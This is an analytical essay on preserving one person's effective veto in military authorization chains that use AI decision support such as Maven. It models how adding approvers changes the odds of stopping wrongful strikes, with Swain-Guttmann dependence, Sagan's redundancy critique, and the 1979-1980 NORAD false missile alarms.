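# Preserving a single human veto in AI-assisted authorization chains

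## The authorization chain and the veto inside it

An authorization chain is the sequence of human and machine steps that a proposed action must pass before anyone carries it out. Armed forces use these chains for air strikes, ship boardings and missile launches because a mistake in any of them can kill people. An approver is a person in the chain who is asked for consent. A veto is one person's power to stop the action whatever the others decide.

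Approvers used to look mostly at material that other people had gathered and sorted, but software now does much of that work. Most of this software is for decision support, meaning that it gathers, ranks or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, picks and attacks targets on its own. The best-known American decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. U.S. forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reported that an Army targeting cell of roughly 20 people had used Maven to match a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003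 Iraq war.

Fewer people now handle more targets, and an obvious safeguard is to add checks, such as a second analyst or another model that grades the first model. It is less clear whether these checks make it easier or harder for any one operator to stop a wrong action.

### One chain, from sensor to crew

In an invented case, a satellite photographs a long truck with a raised boom in a yard at the edge of a town. The truck is a rig for drilling wells, but it looks like a missile launcher.

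The chain starts with the satellite image and whatever a database already holds on the yard, such as its coordinates, past use, and last review date. Nobody has consented to anything yet, but these records limit what everyone later in the chain can see.

Next, a computer-vision model labels the truck as a probable launcher. In Maven, such a detection appears in a yellow box on the user's screen. A language model may add a paragraph summarising older reports about the yard. The label, location and summary go to the next stage, but most of the underlying reports do not unless somebody asks for them.

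An analyst receives the labelled image and decides whether the label is right. If it looks right, the analyst nominates the truck as a target and attaches a folder of supporting material.

A reviewer then checks the nomination. The U.S. Air Force's *AFDP 3-60, Targeting* explains that American doctrine divides this check into vetting and validation. Vetting draws on the wider intelligence community to test the intelligence behind the target. Validation determines whether the target still matters to the enemy system it belongs to and whether attacking it would comply with the law of war. Targets that pass both go onto a prioritized list.

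The commander receives that list with estimates of civilian harm and a proposed weapon for each entry. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the U.S. manual on joint targeting, the commander may approve the list, refuse it, or approve it with changes. Targets whose expected civilian harm exceeds a set threshold go to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

The crew is last in the chain and receives an order with an aimpoint and a time. Under the manual, the force checks planned targets again during execution and sometimes changes or cancels them. The people engaging the target must receive and understand the engagement order.

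The analyst who sees the picture of the truck cannot order a strike, and the commander who can order it may see only a line on a list. Doctrine in the Joint Chiefs' manual is meant to counter this by giving the unit's planners access to the reasoning behind the nomination, but a unit under time pressure may not read the folder.

Real chains can also be much shorter. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) recounts a 2020 test in North Carolina in which a program scanned satellite pictures and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, the system sent a firing message to a rocket launcher, and a rocket destroyed the tank. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports that Palantir's current software allows a similar process, in which one operator approves a target and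 the system connects sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier gave that approval from a phone or tablet.

### Where AI now enters

In conventional targeting, AI-assisted software now performs steps before, between and after the human ones. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that commanders can use Maven, combined with Anthropic's model Claude, to generate target lists by category and rank them by importance. The software also proposes aircraft or launchers for each strike and lets the user compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. Once a human approves, it automatically sends the target data and fire order to the artillery unit (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). This last step matters for vetoes because a faster handover leaves less time to reconsider and stop the order.

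CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigor, but Defense One (2026) warns that the push for speed threatens to overwhelm planners' ability to validate the data. CSIS's figures cover speed and staffing but not error rates, so they can't settle the disagreement.

Nuclear early warning follows the same pattern. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) describe the American system in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and ground radars track objects in flight. Software compares the data with preset thresholds and issues an alert only if at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Officials at command centers check the alert against other sources and pass a credible warning to the top of the chain of command. Only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons.

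AI is most likely to be used in that chain to merge the sensor data and suggest responses. Sources disagree about how much it is already used there. Saltini and colleagues consider it highly likely that integration has begun, but part of their evidence is work by OpenAI and Anthropic with U.S. nuclear weapons laboratories, which is research and risk testing, not missile warning. Two months later, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired Air Force general Shanahan (2025) saw no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into these systems. That seems too strong in the other direction, since the head of U.S. Strategic Command had told the Senate that AI was central to modernising them. Shanahan's more useful point is that AI can enter indirectly, when a system used in ordinary intelligence work shapes what a leader believes about a crisis. The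 leader may not know that any AI was involved.

Supporters hope that faster processing will give leaders more time to think in the less than 30 minutes between launch and impact. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, doubt it, because someone must still verify the system's output. If the software saves two minutes but verification takes three, the President has one minute less to think.

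### Two ways to fail

If the crew destroys the drilling rig, the chain has produced a wrongful action, which is one that goes ahead when it should have been stopped. The term does not imply that anyone acted in bad faith. Suppose instead that the truck was a launcher, but the reviewer, worried about the nearby houses, mistook it for a rig and blocked the strike. This is a wrongful halt, in which someone stops a justified action, and the launcher may fire the next morning.

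Military planners worry about both mistaken strikes and missed opportunities. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list missed opportunities alongside mistakes such as NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the U.S. airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. For urgent targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders to balance the risk to civilians and friendly forces against the danger of not engaging.

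A check's miss rate, the share of wrongful actions it lets through, is an incomplete measure because it leaves out the legitimate actions the check blocks. A reviewer who refuses everything has a miss rate of zero but is useless. Mistaken refusals are often easier to repair than mistaken approvals. A commander can often reorder a strike halted by mistake, though not if the target has since driven away.

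### Who can stop the action

Some procedures give everyone present the power to stop the action. In the Navy drill described in *Gunnery Officer*, a training sheet archived by the Federation of American Scientists, anyone who notices a dangerous condition may call "Silence", and all personnel freeze. Only the on-site supervisor can lift the order, by calling "Carry On". Other procedures reserve the decision for one named person. For example, a President can stop the use of nuclear weapons by declining to use them, but an adviser can only advise against it.

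How the approvals connect matters as much as who holds them. Under serial approval, every approver must consent, so any one of them can stop the action. With alternative paths, any one route is enough to carry out the action, so a refusal on one does not stop it. Engineers call both arrangements redundancy, since the word covers any case in which more than one component or person does a job that one could do. The shared term can mislead, because a redundant approver makes a strike harder to carry out, while a redundant route makes it easier.

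American nuclear command contains both arrangements. The two-sensor rule is serial, since a single detection cannot raise an alert. The communications network has alternative paths, including fixed transmitters and relay aircraft, so that an order gets through even if an enemy destroys some of them. A relay crew that refused to pass on a launch order would therefore not necessarily stop it.

Conventional targeting also has alternative paths. Under the Joint Chiefs' manual, commanders should define the situations, if any, in which destroying an urgent threat immediately outweighs the risk of duplicated effort. Two units may then pursue the same truck. If the first crew sees a drill and holds fire, the second may still shoot, so the first crew's refusal does not by itself prevent the strike.

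### What makes a veto effective

A veto is formal if it exists on paper, and effective if its holder has the information, judgment, willingness and means to use it. Official promises to keep a human in the loop usually secure the formal kind. Amoroso and colleagues illustrate the difference with press reports on Israeli targeting in Gaza. An anonymous officer, who on paper could reject any name, told reporters of spending about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

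A person with an effective veto needs four things: evidence that would reveal the error, the judgment to weigh it, the willingness to act, and a stop order that works. These categories overlap, and they are a way of sorting the material, not an established theory. Amoroso and colleagues set similar requirements, which fall mostly under evidence and judgment. They require that people be able to assess whether a system's inferences are true, form considered judgments about its recommendations, foresee the effects of acting on them, and filter its advice.

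Evidence comes first because no later step can replace it. A commander who reads "launcher" on a list cannot discover the drill. If the analyst, the reviewer and the commander all rely on the same label, one wrong label makes all three checks fail at once (a common-mode failure), and adding a fourth person who reads that label does not help.

Even when the screen shows the right picture, the approver still has to weigh it. Haste makes this harder, and so does automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output or to overlook what it did not flag. Probasco reported that Army leaders hope to reach a thousand decisions an hour, choosing and dismissing targets. If a cell of 20 people made all of those decisions, each person would make 50 an hour, with 72 seconds for each. If two people had to look at every target, the same staff would have only 36 seconds for each look.

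People who spot an error may still be unwilling to object. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an operator who overrides the system is held personally responsible if the override goes wrong, whereas one who follows it can blame the machine. The presence of other approvers can also make a person less willing to object, through diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less duty to act when others could. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who reported a 1983 missile warning as false, is famous partly because he did not leave that decision to someone else.

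Finally, the veto has to reach whoever would execute the action. The message or act that carries it is a stop order. The crew must receive and understand it, just as with the order to fire, but it must also arrive while the weapon can still be recalled. The Navy's "Silence" works because everyone concerned can hear it. An analyst who realises at noon that the truck was a rig may have no such way to reach an aircraft that took off at eleven.

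### Two questions that can have opposite answers

Whether one operator's veto still counts is a narrower question than whether the whole chain stops more wrongful actions. The veto counts if, when an action is wrongful, that operator would notice, refuse, and by refusing halt it, even if everyone else approved.

A hypothetical example shows how the answers can differ. An operator working alone stops 70 of every 100 wrongful strikes. The command then adds two more approvers. Knowing that others will look, the operator checks less closely and stops only 40. The two new approvers together stop another 40 of the remaining 60. The chain now stops 80 instead of 70, but the operator's own miss rate has doubled from 30 percent to 60. Removing the new approvers would make the chain worse, even as the operator's veto recovered.

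Only the first question would matter if the newcomers were equally good at catching every kind of error, since people near the yard don't care who spared them. But suppose that ten of the 100 wrongful strikes come from a bad database entry that only the original operator can notice. Alone, the operator stopped seven of those ten. In the larger chain, the operator stops four, and nobody else stops any.

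## How extra approvals change the odds of stopping a wrong action

The theory of redundant checks began with computers. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) asked how a machine could give dependable answers when any of its parts might fail. He proposed building three copies, feeding them the same data and accepting whatever answer at least two of them gave. If each copy errs with probability η and the errors are independent, meaning that an error in one copy doesn't change the chance of an error in another, the majority errs with probability 3η² − 2η³. For example, if each copy is wrong 20 percent of the time, the majority is wrong about 10 percent of the time.

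Von Neumann attached two conditions to this result. The copies must err independently; otherwise, he could guarantee only that the majority's error rate would not exceed the sum of the three copies' rates, here 60 percent. The part that counts the votes must also err in fewer than a sixth of cases, or three copies do worse than one.

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau applied the idea of redundancy to government, where reformers wanted to cut every duplicated office. Landau argued that duplication was worthwhile because arithmetic increases in redundancy give geometric increases in reliability, according to passages quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* He also warned that an organization stripped to its minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors, according to Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the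 height of folly* (2021).

Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* includes a car brake example from Jonathan Bendor, who developed Landau's argument. If a car has two independent brake circuits, either of which can stop it, and each fails one time in ten, both fail together one time in 100. With a third circuit, all three fail together one time in 1,000.

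### Approvers in series

Under serial approval, a wrongful action goes ahead only if every approver misses it. If each approver misses a fraction m of wrongful actions and their mistakes are independent, n approvers together miss a fraction mⁿ. With m at 0.2, one approver lets through 20 percent of wrongful actions, two let through 4 percent, and three let through 0.8 percent.

Adding approvers also increases wrongful halts. Suppose three approvers each independently halt 5 percent of justified actions. If an action needs all three approvals, about 85.7 percent of justified actions pass (0.95³ ≈ 0.857) and about 14 percent are wrongly halted.

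The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied the same trade-off in organizations that choose projects. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* compares hierarchies, where a project needs approval at each level, with polyarchies, where any of several decision-makers can adopt it. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but rejects more good ones. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, Heimann (1993) extended Landau's theory to cover both kinds of error and applied it to NASA, which can err by launching an unsafe shuttle or by grounding a safe one.

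The table shows how much the odds depend on how the approvals are combined. In it, every approver misses 20 percent of wrong actions and wrongly halts 5 percent of correct ones, and all mistakes are independent.

| Arrangement | Wrongful actions that go ahead | Justified actions halted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One approver | 20% | 5% |
| Three in series, all must consent | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Three voting, majority decides | 10.4% | 0.7% |
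| Three alternative paths, any one suffices | 48.8% | 0.01% |

The arrangement in the last row stops fewer wrongful actions than a single approver would. If the operator on each route refuses a wrongful action with probability 0.8, all three refuse only 51 percent of the time (0.8³ = 0.512). Blanken and Lepore (2012) point out in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy* that armed forces deliberately build their communications networks this way, so a mistaken order to fire is as hard to block as a correct one.

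Each approver added in series also blocks more justified strikes for every wrongful one prevented. If 50 of 1,000 proposed strikes are wrongful, a single approver lets 10 of them through and blocks about 48 justified strikes. A second approver prevents eight of those 10 and blocks about 45 more justified strikes, or fewer than six for each wrongful strike prevented. A third prevents 1.6 more wrongful strikes on average and blocks another 43 justified ones, or about 27 for each wrongful strike prevented.

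Whether the extra wrongful halts are acceptable depends on the stakes. A commander who considers a wrongful strike 20 times as bad as a wrongful halt should add a second approver but not a third. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) similarly find the best size of each kind of organization by weighing the two errors against each other and against the cost of more evaluation.

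### How often one refusal makes the difference

A refusal is decisive if the action would have gone ahead without it. An operator working alone with a miss rate of 0.2 makes a decisive refusal in 80 percent of wrongful actions. As one of three independent approvers in series, each with the same miss rate, the operator makes a decisive refusal only by catching an error that the other two miss, which happens in 3.2 percent of wrongful actions (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8). The chain as a whole stops 99.2 percent of wrongful actions, up from 80 percent with one operator.

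The operator keeps the same power to stop wrongful actions. He or she still notices 80 of every 100, and each refusal would still halt the action even if both colleagues approved. But the colleagues usually refuse too, and at least two of the three people object to about 90 percent of wrongful actions.

How often an operator is decisive is therefore a poor measure of whether their veto is effective. On the three alternative paths in the table, no operator can stop an action alone, yet each is decisive in 51 percent of wrongful actions because one careless consent lets the action through even if everyone else refuses.

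Operators who work out that only 3.2 percent of wrongful actions depend on them may read the folder less carefully. The formula mⁿ assumes that their level of care stays the same.

### When approvers share their mistakes

It also assumes that approvers fail independently, which is hard to believe of people who have had the same training and are looking at the same screen. In their 1983 handbook of human reliability for nuclear power plants, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann defined five levels of dependence between one person's failure and the next person's. Each level has a formula for the chance that a person fails if the previous person has just failed. In the table, m is the person's ordinary miss rate, which is 0.2 in the last two columns.

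| Dependence | Miss rate after the previous person missed | With m = 0.2 | Three approvers together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | m | 0.20 | 0.008 |
| Low | (1 + 19m)/20 | 0.24 | 0.012 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6m)/7 | 0.31 | 0.020 |
| High | (1 + m)/2 | 0.60 | 0.072 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 0.200 |

Low dependence raises a later approver's miss rate by one-twentieth of the gap between its ordinary value and 100 percent, moderate dependence by one-seventh, and high dependence by half. Under high dependence, three approvers miss 7.2 percent of wrongful actions, nine times as many as the independent calculation predicts. At that level, even a checker who almost never errs alone would miss at least half of the errors that the previous person missed.

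Swain and Guttmann chose these fractions by expert judgment, so the third decimal place means little. The formulas are more useful for showing how quickly dependence between approvers reduces the benefit of adding them. Three highly dependent approvers do better than one but worse than two independent approvers, who miss 4 percent of wrong actions.

Checkers who work separately can still make the same mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 versions of one program, which students at two universities wrote separately. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test inputs. Six versions never failed, and most of the others failed on fewer than one input in a thousand. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, roughly ten times as many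 as expected if the versions had failed independently. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and students who had not copied from one another still made mistakes in the same places.

*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) divides related failures into those that one component induces in another and those that come from a common external cause. Both can occur in an authorization chain. A reviewer may approve the drilling rig from the earlier example because the analyst already did, which is an induced failure. Or a bad database entry may mislead both of them independently. Having them work in separate rooms might help with the induced failure, but it would not correct the database entry.

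A small change to the formula captures errors that nobody in the chain can see. Let g be the share of wrongful actions that look correct to every approver, and let m be the miss rate on the rest. The chain then misses

g + (1 − g)mⁿ

and however many approvers the command adds, this never falls below g. With g at 5 percent and m at 0.2, one approver misses 24 percent of wrongful actions and three miss 5.8 percent. Ten approvers miss 5.0 percent.

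With three approvers, nearly nine-tenths of the errors that still get through are ones nobody could have seen. A fourth approver reading the same material would lower the overall miss rate only from 5.8 to 5.2 percent. Better evidence that halved the share of invisible errors would lower it to 3.3 percent with no extra approver.

The same reasoning changes the estimate of how much one operator adds. Suppose one of the three approvers has a separate source, perhaps a live camera feed, and misses only the usual 20 percent of the errors hidden from the other two. That operator is now decisive in 7 percent of wrongful actions, up from 3.2 percent. In more than half of those cases, the other two could not have noticed the error. The chain as a whole misses 1.8 percent of wrongful actions.

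### How far checkers can relax before two are worse than one

So far we have assumed that each approver checks equally hard in every arrangement. If people check less carefully when someone else is also checking, adding a second checker can make the chain less likely to stop a wrong action, but only if their care drops enough.

Suppose one checker working alone catches 80 percent of wrongful actions, and each of two independent checkers catches a smaller share, c. The pair misses a share (1 − c)² of wrongful actions. It does worse than the single checker when (1 − c)² exceeds 0.2, which happens when c is below about 55 percent.

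The break-even catch rate for n checkers, at which together they do as well as one checker working alone, is 1 minus the nth root of the lone checker's miss rate. Each person's catch rate would have to drop a lot before extra checkers did any harm. If a lone checker catches four errors in five, two checkers are worse than one only if each misses nearly half the errors. Three are worse than one if each catches less than about 42 percent, and four if each catches less than about 33 percent.

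Dependence between checkers makes the break-even much easier to reach. If the second checker's miss rate follows the handbook's formula for high dependence, the pair does worse than one person who catches 80 percent of errors once each checker's own rate falls below about 69 percent. At 65 percent each, two independent checkers would still do much better than that one person, but two highly dependent checkers would do worse.

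Any drop in a checker's own catch rate weakens that person's veto, even when the chain as a whole improves. If both checkers relax to 60 percent and remain independent, the chain catches 84 percent of wrong actions, up from 80 percent with one checker. But each person's own miss rate doubles from 20 to 40 percent, as it did for the operator in the earlier example who was joined by two others.

*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) models a team whose self-interested members each choose how carefully to monitor a system. Monitoring takes effort, and every member suffers the same punishment if an error gets through. As the team grows, each member's effort makes less difference to the outcome, so everyone checks less. Whether the team as a whole gets worse at catching errors depends on how quickly the required effort rises as monitoring becomes more careful.

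In Cheng's model, adding members lowers a team's failure rate only if the marginal effort needed to reduce a member's miss rate changes more than proportionally with that rate, a condition Cheng states as an elasticity. Suppose it always takes the same extra effort to halve one's miss rate, whether from 40 percent to 20 or from 4 percent to 2. If all members check equally hard, each then relaxes just enough to cancel the benefit of the added checkers. One checker catches 80 percent of wrong actions, each of two catches 55 percent, and each of three catches 42 percent, so the team's overall miss rate stays at 20 percent.

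If each further halving takes more effort than the last, extra checkers do help. That seems the more realistic case for reading a target folder, where a quick look finds the obvious errors and the subtle ones take hours. If each halving takes less effort than the last, extra checkers make the team less safe. Cheng's members care only about effort and punishment, and a conscientious officer might not relax at all, so the model says what could happen rather than how people do behave. (The experiments on people who share responsibility come later.)

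### Sagan's three objections

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to post more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) gave three reasons why more guards could make the sites less secure.

In a common-mode error, an added component brings down all the others. In a passage that Farnam Street reproduces, Sagan imagines an aircraft on which 40 percent of engine failures destroy the remaining engines, for example by starting a fire. Suppose each engine fails on one flight in 100, and the aircraft can fly on any one surviving engine. The chance of losing the aircraft is then 1.0 percent with one engine, 0.8 percent with two and 1.2 percent with three. A second engine helps, but a third adds more risk than it removes. Sagan reports that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it decided to give the 777 two engines.

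For guards, the equivalent of the engine fire is an insider who helps the attackers. The equivalent for approvers is less obvious. If everyone else in a serial chain keeps checking exactly as before, adding another approver can't increase the number of wrongful actions, however careless that approver is. The added approver can do harm only by changing what the others see or do, as a labelling model can when it mislabels a drilling rig as a launcher.

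Sagan's next reason is shirking, which he attributes to diffusion of responsibility. He thinks engineers rarely consider it because spare machine parts, unlike guards, are unaware of each other.

The last is overcompensation, where people feel safer and take bigger risks. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal and its backup seal in a booster joint both failed in the cold. The night before the launch, four senior managers at Morton Thiokol, the booster's maker, dropped their support for a postponement after a NASA official reminded them of the backup. None of them considered that the cold might weaken both seals.

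The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained Challenger differently, blaming rules and a culture that had gradually made the risk look acceptable. But Sagan's reading has some direct support, because one of the Thiokol managers later described the group's reasoning, which included the backup seal.

Overcompensation could matter a lot in targeting, because extra approvals might encourage a command to nominate a larger number of doubtful targets. Three independent approvers let through one twenty-fifth as many wrongful actions as a single approver, so the command would have to propose 25 times as many to cancel the benefit. If the approvers were highly dependent, proposing fewer than three times as many would cancel it. A command that used AI to multiply its nominations could easily propose that many.

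### A simulation and a reply

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer and found support for two of them. The simulated authorities see that security is below the level they want and keep hiring guards to close the gap. With none of Sagan's mechanisms switched on, the added guards close it.

Common-mode error made hiring more guards backfire. Managers could supervise only a fixed number of guards, so infiltrators got in more easily as the force grew. Security rose at first and then fell, which prompted more hiring. Security didn't decline this way when managers expanded their capacity to supervise along with the force. Shirking alone made the force inefficient without causing a lasting decline in security, but it made the infiltration problem worse. Overcompensation alone didn't backfire either, but it left the system more exposed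 to infiltration.

The finding that shirking is merely inefficient depends heavily on the assumption that guards' effectiveness never drops below 55 percent and that the authorities can afford to keep hiring. Ghaffarzadegan lists the equations in an earlier conference version of the paper. Ten guards are enough for the simulated sites, and all ten work at full effectiveness. With 12 guards, each works at 70 percent, so the force is equivalent to 8.4 fully effective guards. Fifteen guards are equivalent to nine. The larger force catches up with the original ten only at about 17 guards, so a site that went from ten to 12 and stopped there would be less secure than before. Few commands would add enough approvers to get past such a dip, so they can take little reassurance from the finding.

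Yellman argued that Sagan overstated the pitfalls of redundancy. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought redundancy, as Sagan discussed it, had little relevance to guarding nuclear sites. Part of the difficulty is that a single guard may be unable to fight off an attack alone, so a second guard isn't really a spare. Approvers in series fit the theory better, since any one of them can stop the action.

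Bunn (2004) replied to Sagan in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. He agreed that it is wrong to treat guards as machine parts that don't affect each other, and added reasons for concern, such as tired guards on longer shifts and rushed background checks. But he pointed out that Sagan had shown only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that adding guards would be a mistake.

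Bunn's main evidence was that Sagan's result depended heavily on the numbers he had assumed. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are 84 percent effective, four are barely better than one, and six provide no protection. Bunn changed only the size of the reduction, making it 15 percent of each guard's current effectiveness. Combined effectiveness then peaks at about 92 percent with five guards and declines slowly as more are added. If the reduction is only 5 percent, a handful of guards brings combined effectiveness close to 100 percent.

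He also described how working alongside others could make people more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a serious attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay. Similarly, an approver who expects to object alone might find it easier to refuse if a colleague shares the doubt.

Nobody knew which of these curves was right, so Bunn proposed measuring how guards performed in forces of different sizes. Nuclear sites already ran mock attacks, using weapons similar to those in laser tag, that could provide the data. He wanted outsiders to design the exercises because guard forces were unlikely to take seriously the idea that their own members shirked. But guards know when they are being tested and may shirk less. A command could avoid that problem with approvers by adding known errors, such as old images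 of drilling rigs, to simulated target queues without identifying them. It could then count how many each person caught alone, in pairs and in threes.

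## Nuclear false alarms from 1979 to 1983 and what stopped each one

Between 1979 and 1983, warning systems in the United States and the Soviet Union falsely reported missile attacks, and the officers on duty had minutes to work out whether the reports were real. They correctly judged every one to be false. In the American cases, they did so mainly because they could check a second source of information that the fault had not affected.

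### The American warning system

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the American alarms for the Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes a system that, like today's, combined heat-sensing satellites with radars. The system watched for missiles from submarines near the coast and from Soviet silos about 30 minutes' flight away. Because satellites and radars respond to different things, an odd reflection that causes a false detection in one will probably not cause one in the other.

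The data went to four command posts. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside a mountain in Colorado, judged whether an attack was under way. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), in Nebraska, ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The other two were the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and its alternate in Maryland.

The satellites and the newest submarine-watching radars sent data directly to all four posts. Every other sensor sent data only to NORAD, whose computers analysed it and passed on the results. So a duty officer at SAC or the Pentagon could compare two displays, one showing data directly from some of the sensors and the other showing NORAD's results.

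When something looked suspicious, the posts held one of three kinds of telephone conference. A missile display conference brought together the duty officers. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference added senior officials such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and its members could order steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the President. Hart and Goldwater counted how often each kind took place.

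| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

All the routine conferences followed either a real physical signal or a change in the sensors' setup, not computer faults that produced false messages. NORAD thought such faults happened two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of them before June 1980.

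Two of the four threat assessment conferences began with real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine missile. According to *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), the radar was one of three on the West Coast, and it reported with high confidence that the missile would land 150 nautical miles off the coast. William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, thought the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have called in Brzezinski and the Secretary of Defense. The officers considered doing so but held off.

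On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Navy fired practice missiles from near the Kuril Islands, and the possible landing area for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the threat assessment conference ended five minutes later, when the missiles had come down in Kamchatka.

The other two conferences, in November 1979 and June 1980, concerned missiles that did not exist.

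### 9 November 1979: a test in the live system

NORAD was testing new software with a simulated world war when the simulation reached the live warning display. U.S. Space Force historians describe the simulation as running on an offline backup system and involving hundreds of artificial launch messages. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff that his investigators could not reproduce the failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Newspapers, however, reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape.

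The false display showed about 1,400 missiles, by the National Security Archive's count, and appeared at SAC and the Pentagon as well as at NORAD. The simulation was designed to resemble a mass attack, so at first no one could tell from the display alone that it was false.

The best contemporary account is *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, in which Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained the episode to President Carter. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles, but within 60 seconds officials at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that their direct feeds did not match it. Both the satellites and the radars were working, but the satellites had seen no launches and the radars had detected none of the missiles. NORAD's own staff began to notice inconsistencies after about a minute.

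NORAD still launched ten fighters, and the President's emergency command aircraft took off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles also went on full alert. Brown, however, told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown had reason to be reassuring, but the archive, which is critical of the Pentagon's handling of the alarm, does not report a bomber alert that day either.

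Accounts of how long the alarm lasted range from three minutes to eight, largely because they time different things. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, test data flowed into the live system for three minutes, and it took eight minutes for NORAD to formally assess that no attack was under way. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), written by an Air Force officer, says NORAD realised and corrected the error in three minutes, which seems to confuse the two periods. Brown's figure of "less than six minutes" apparently covers the time until the threat assessment conference rejected the warning. A National Security Archive headline states that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack *was* under way, but it is probably missing a "no", since NORAD rejected the warning in every other account.

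By Brzezinski's estimate, a President facing a real attack would have had only three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate, so the difference between one minute and eight matters. The duty officers had good reason to doubt the warning well within that time, but NORAD's formal answer may have come after it had run out.

### 3 June 1980: a failed chip

The next false attack was much less convincing. A brief, similar error preceded it on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the alternate command center's showed 9,000. Nobody called a conference, but NORAD began looking for the cause.

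In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed what happened next. The minute-by-minute timings below come mostly from the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper written in July 1980, and the hour comes from Hart and Goldwater.

| Time (a.m., Eastern) | Event on 3 June |
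| --- | --- |
| 2:25 | SAC's display shows two submarine missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds. SAC phones NORAD, which has detected none. |
| 2:27 | SAC orders crews to board their bombers and tankers and start the engines. |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports all clear. |
| 2:29 | With its display now clear, SAC apparently tells crews to shut down engines but stay aboard. |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles. |
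| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles. |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon convenes a missile display conference. Its display soon shows 220 missiles that have already landed. |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false. |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon upgrades the call to a threat assessment conference. |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off. |
| 2:54 | NORAD gives a formal "no". |
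| 2:57 | The Pentagon ends the conference. |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert. |

Air Force staff told the Senate investigators that every post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. They gave three reasons. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the posts were seeing different numbers. (An officer in an undamaged Pentagon could also draw his own conclusions about the 220 missiles that had landed.)

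A faulty chip that cost less than 50 cents caused the alarm. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message to show that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip was randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its own screens stayed normal while SAC's showed incoming missiles.

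The faulty-chip explanation has gaps. Podvig notes that random 2s can't turn zeros into the 9,000 missiles falsely reported on 28 May. Brown later wrote to Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

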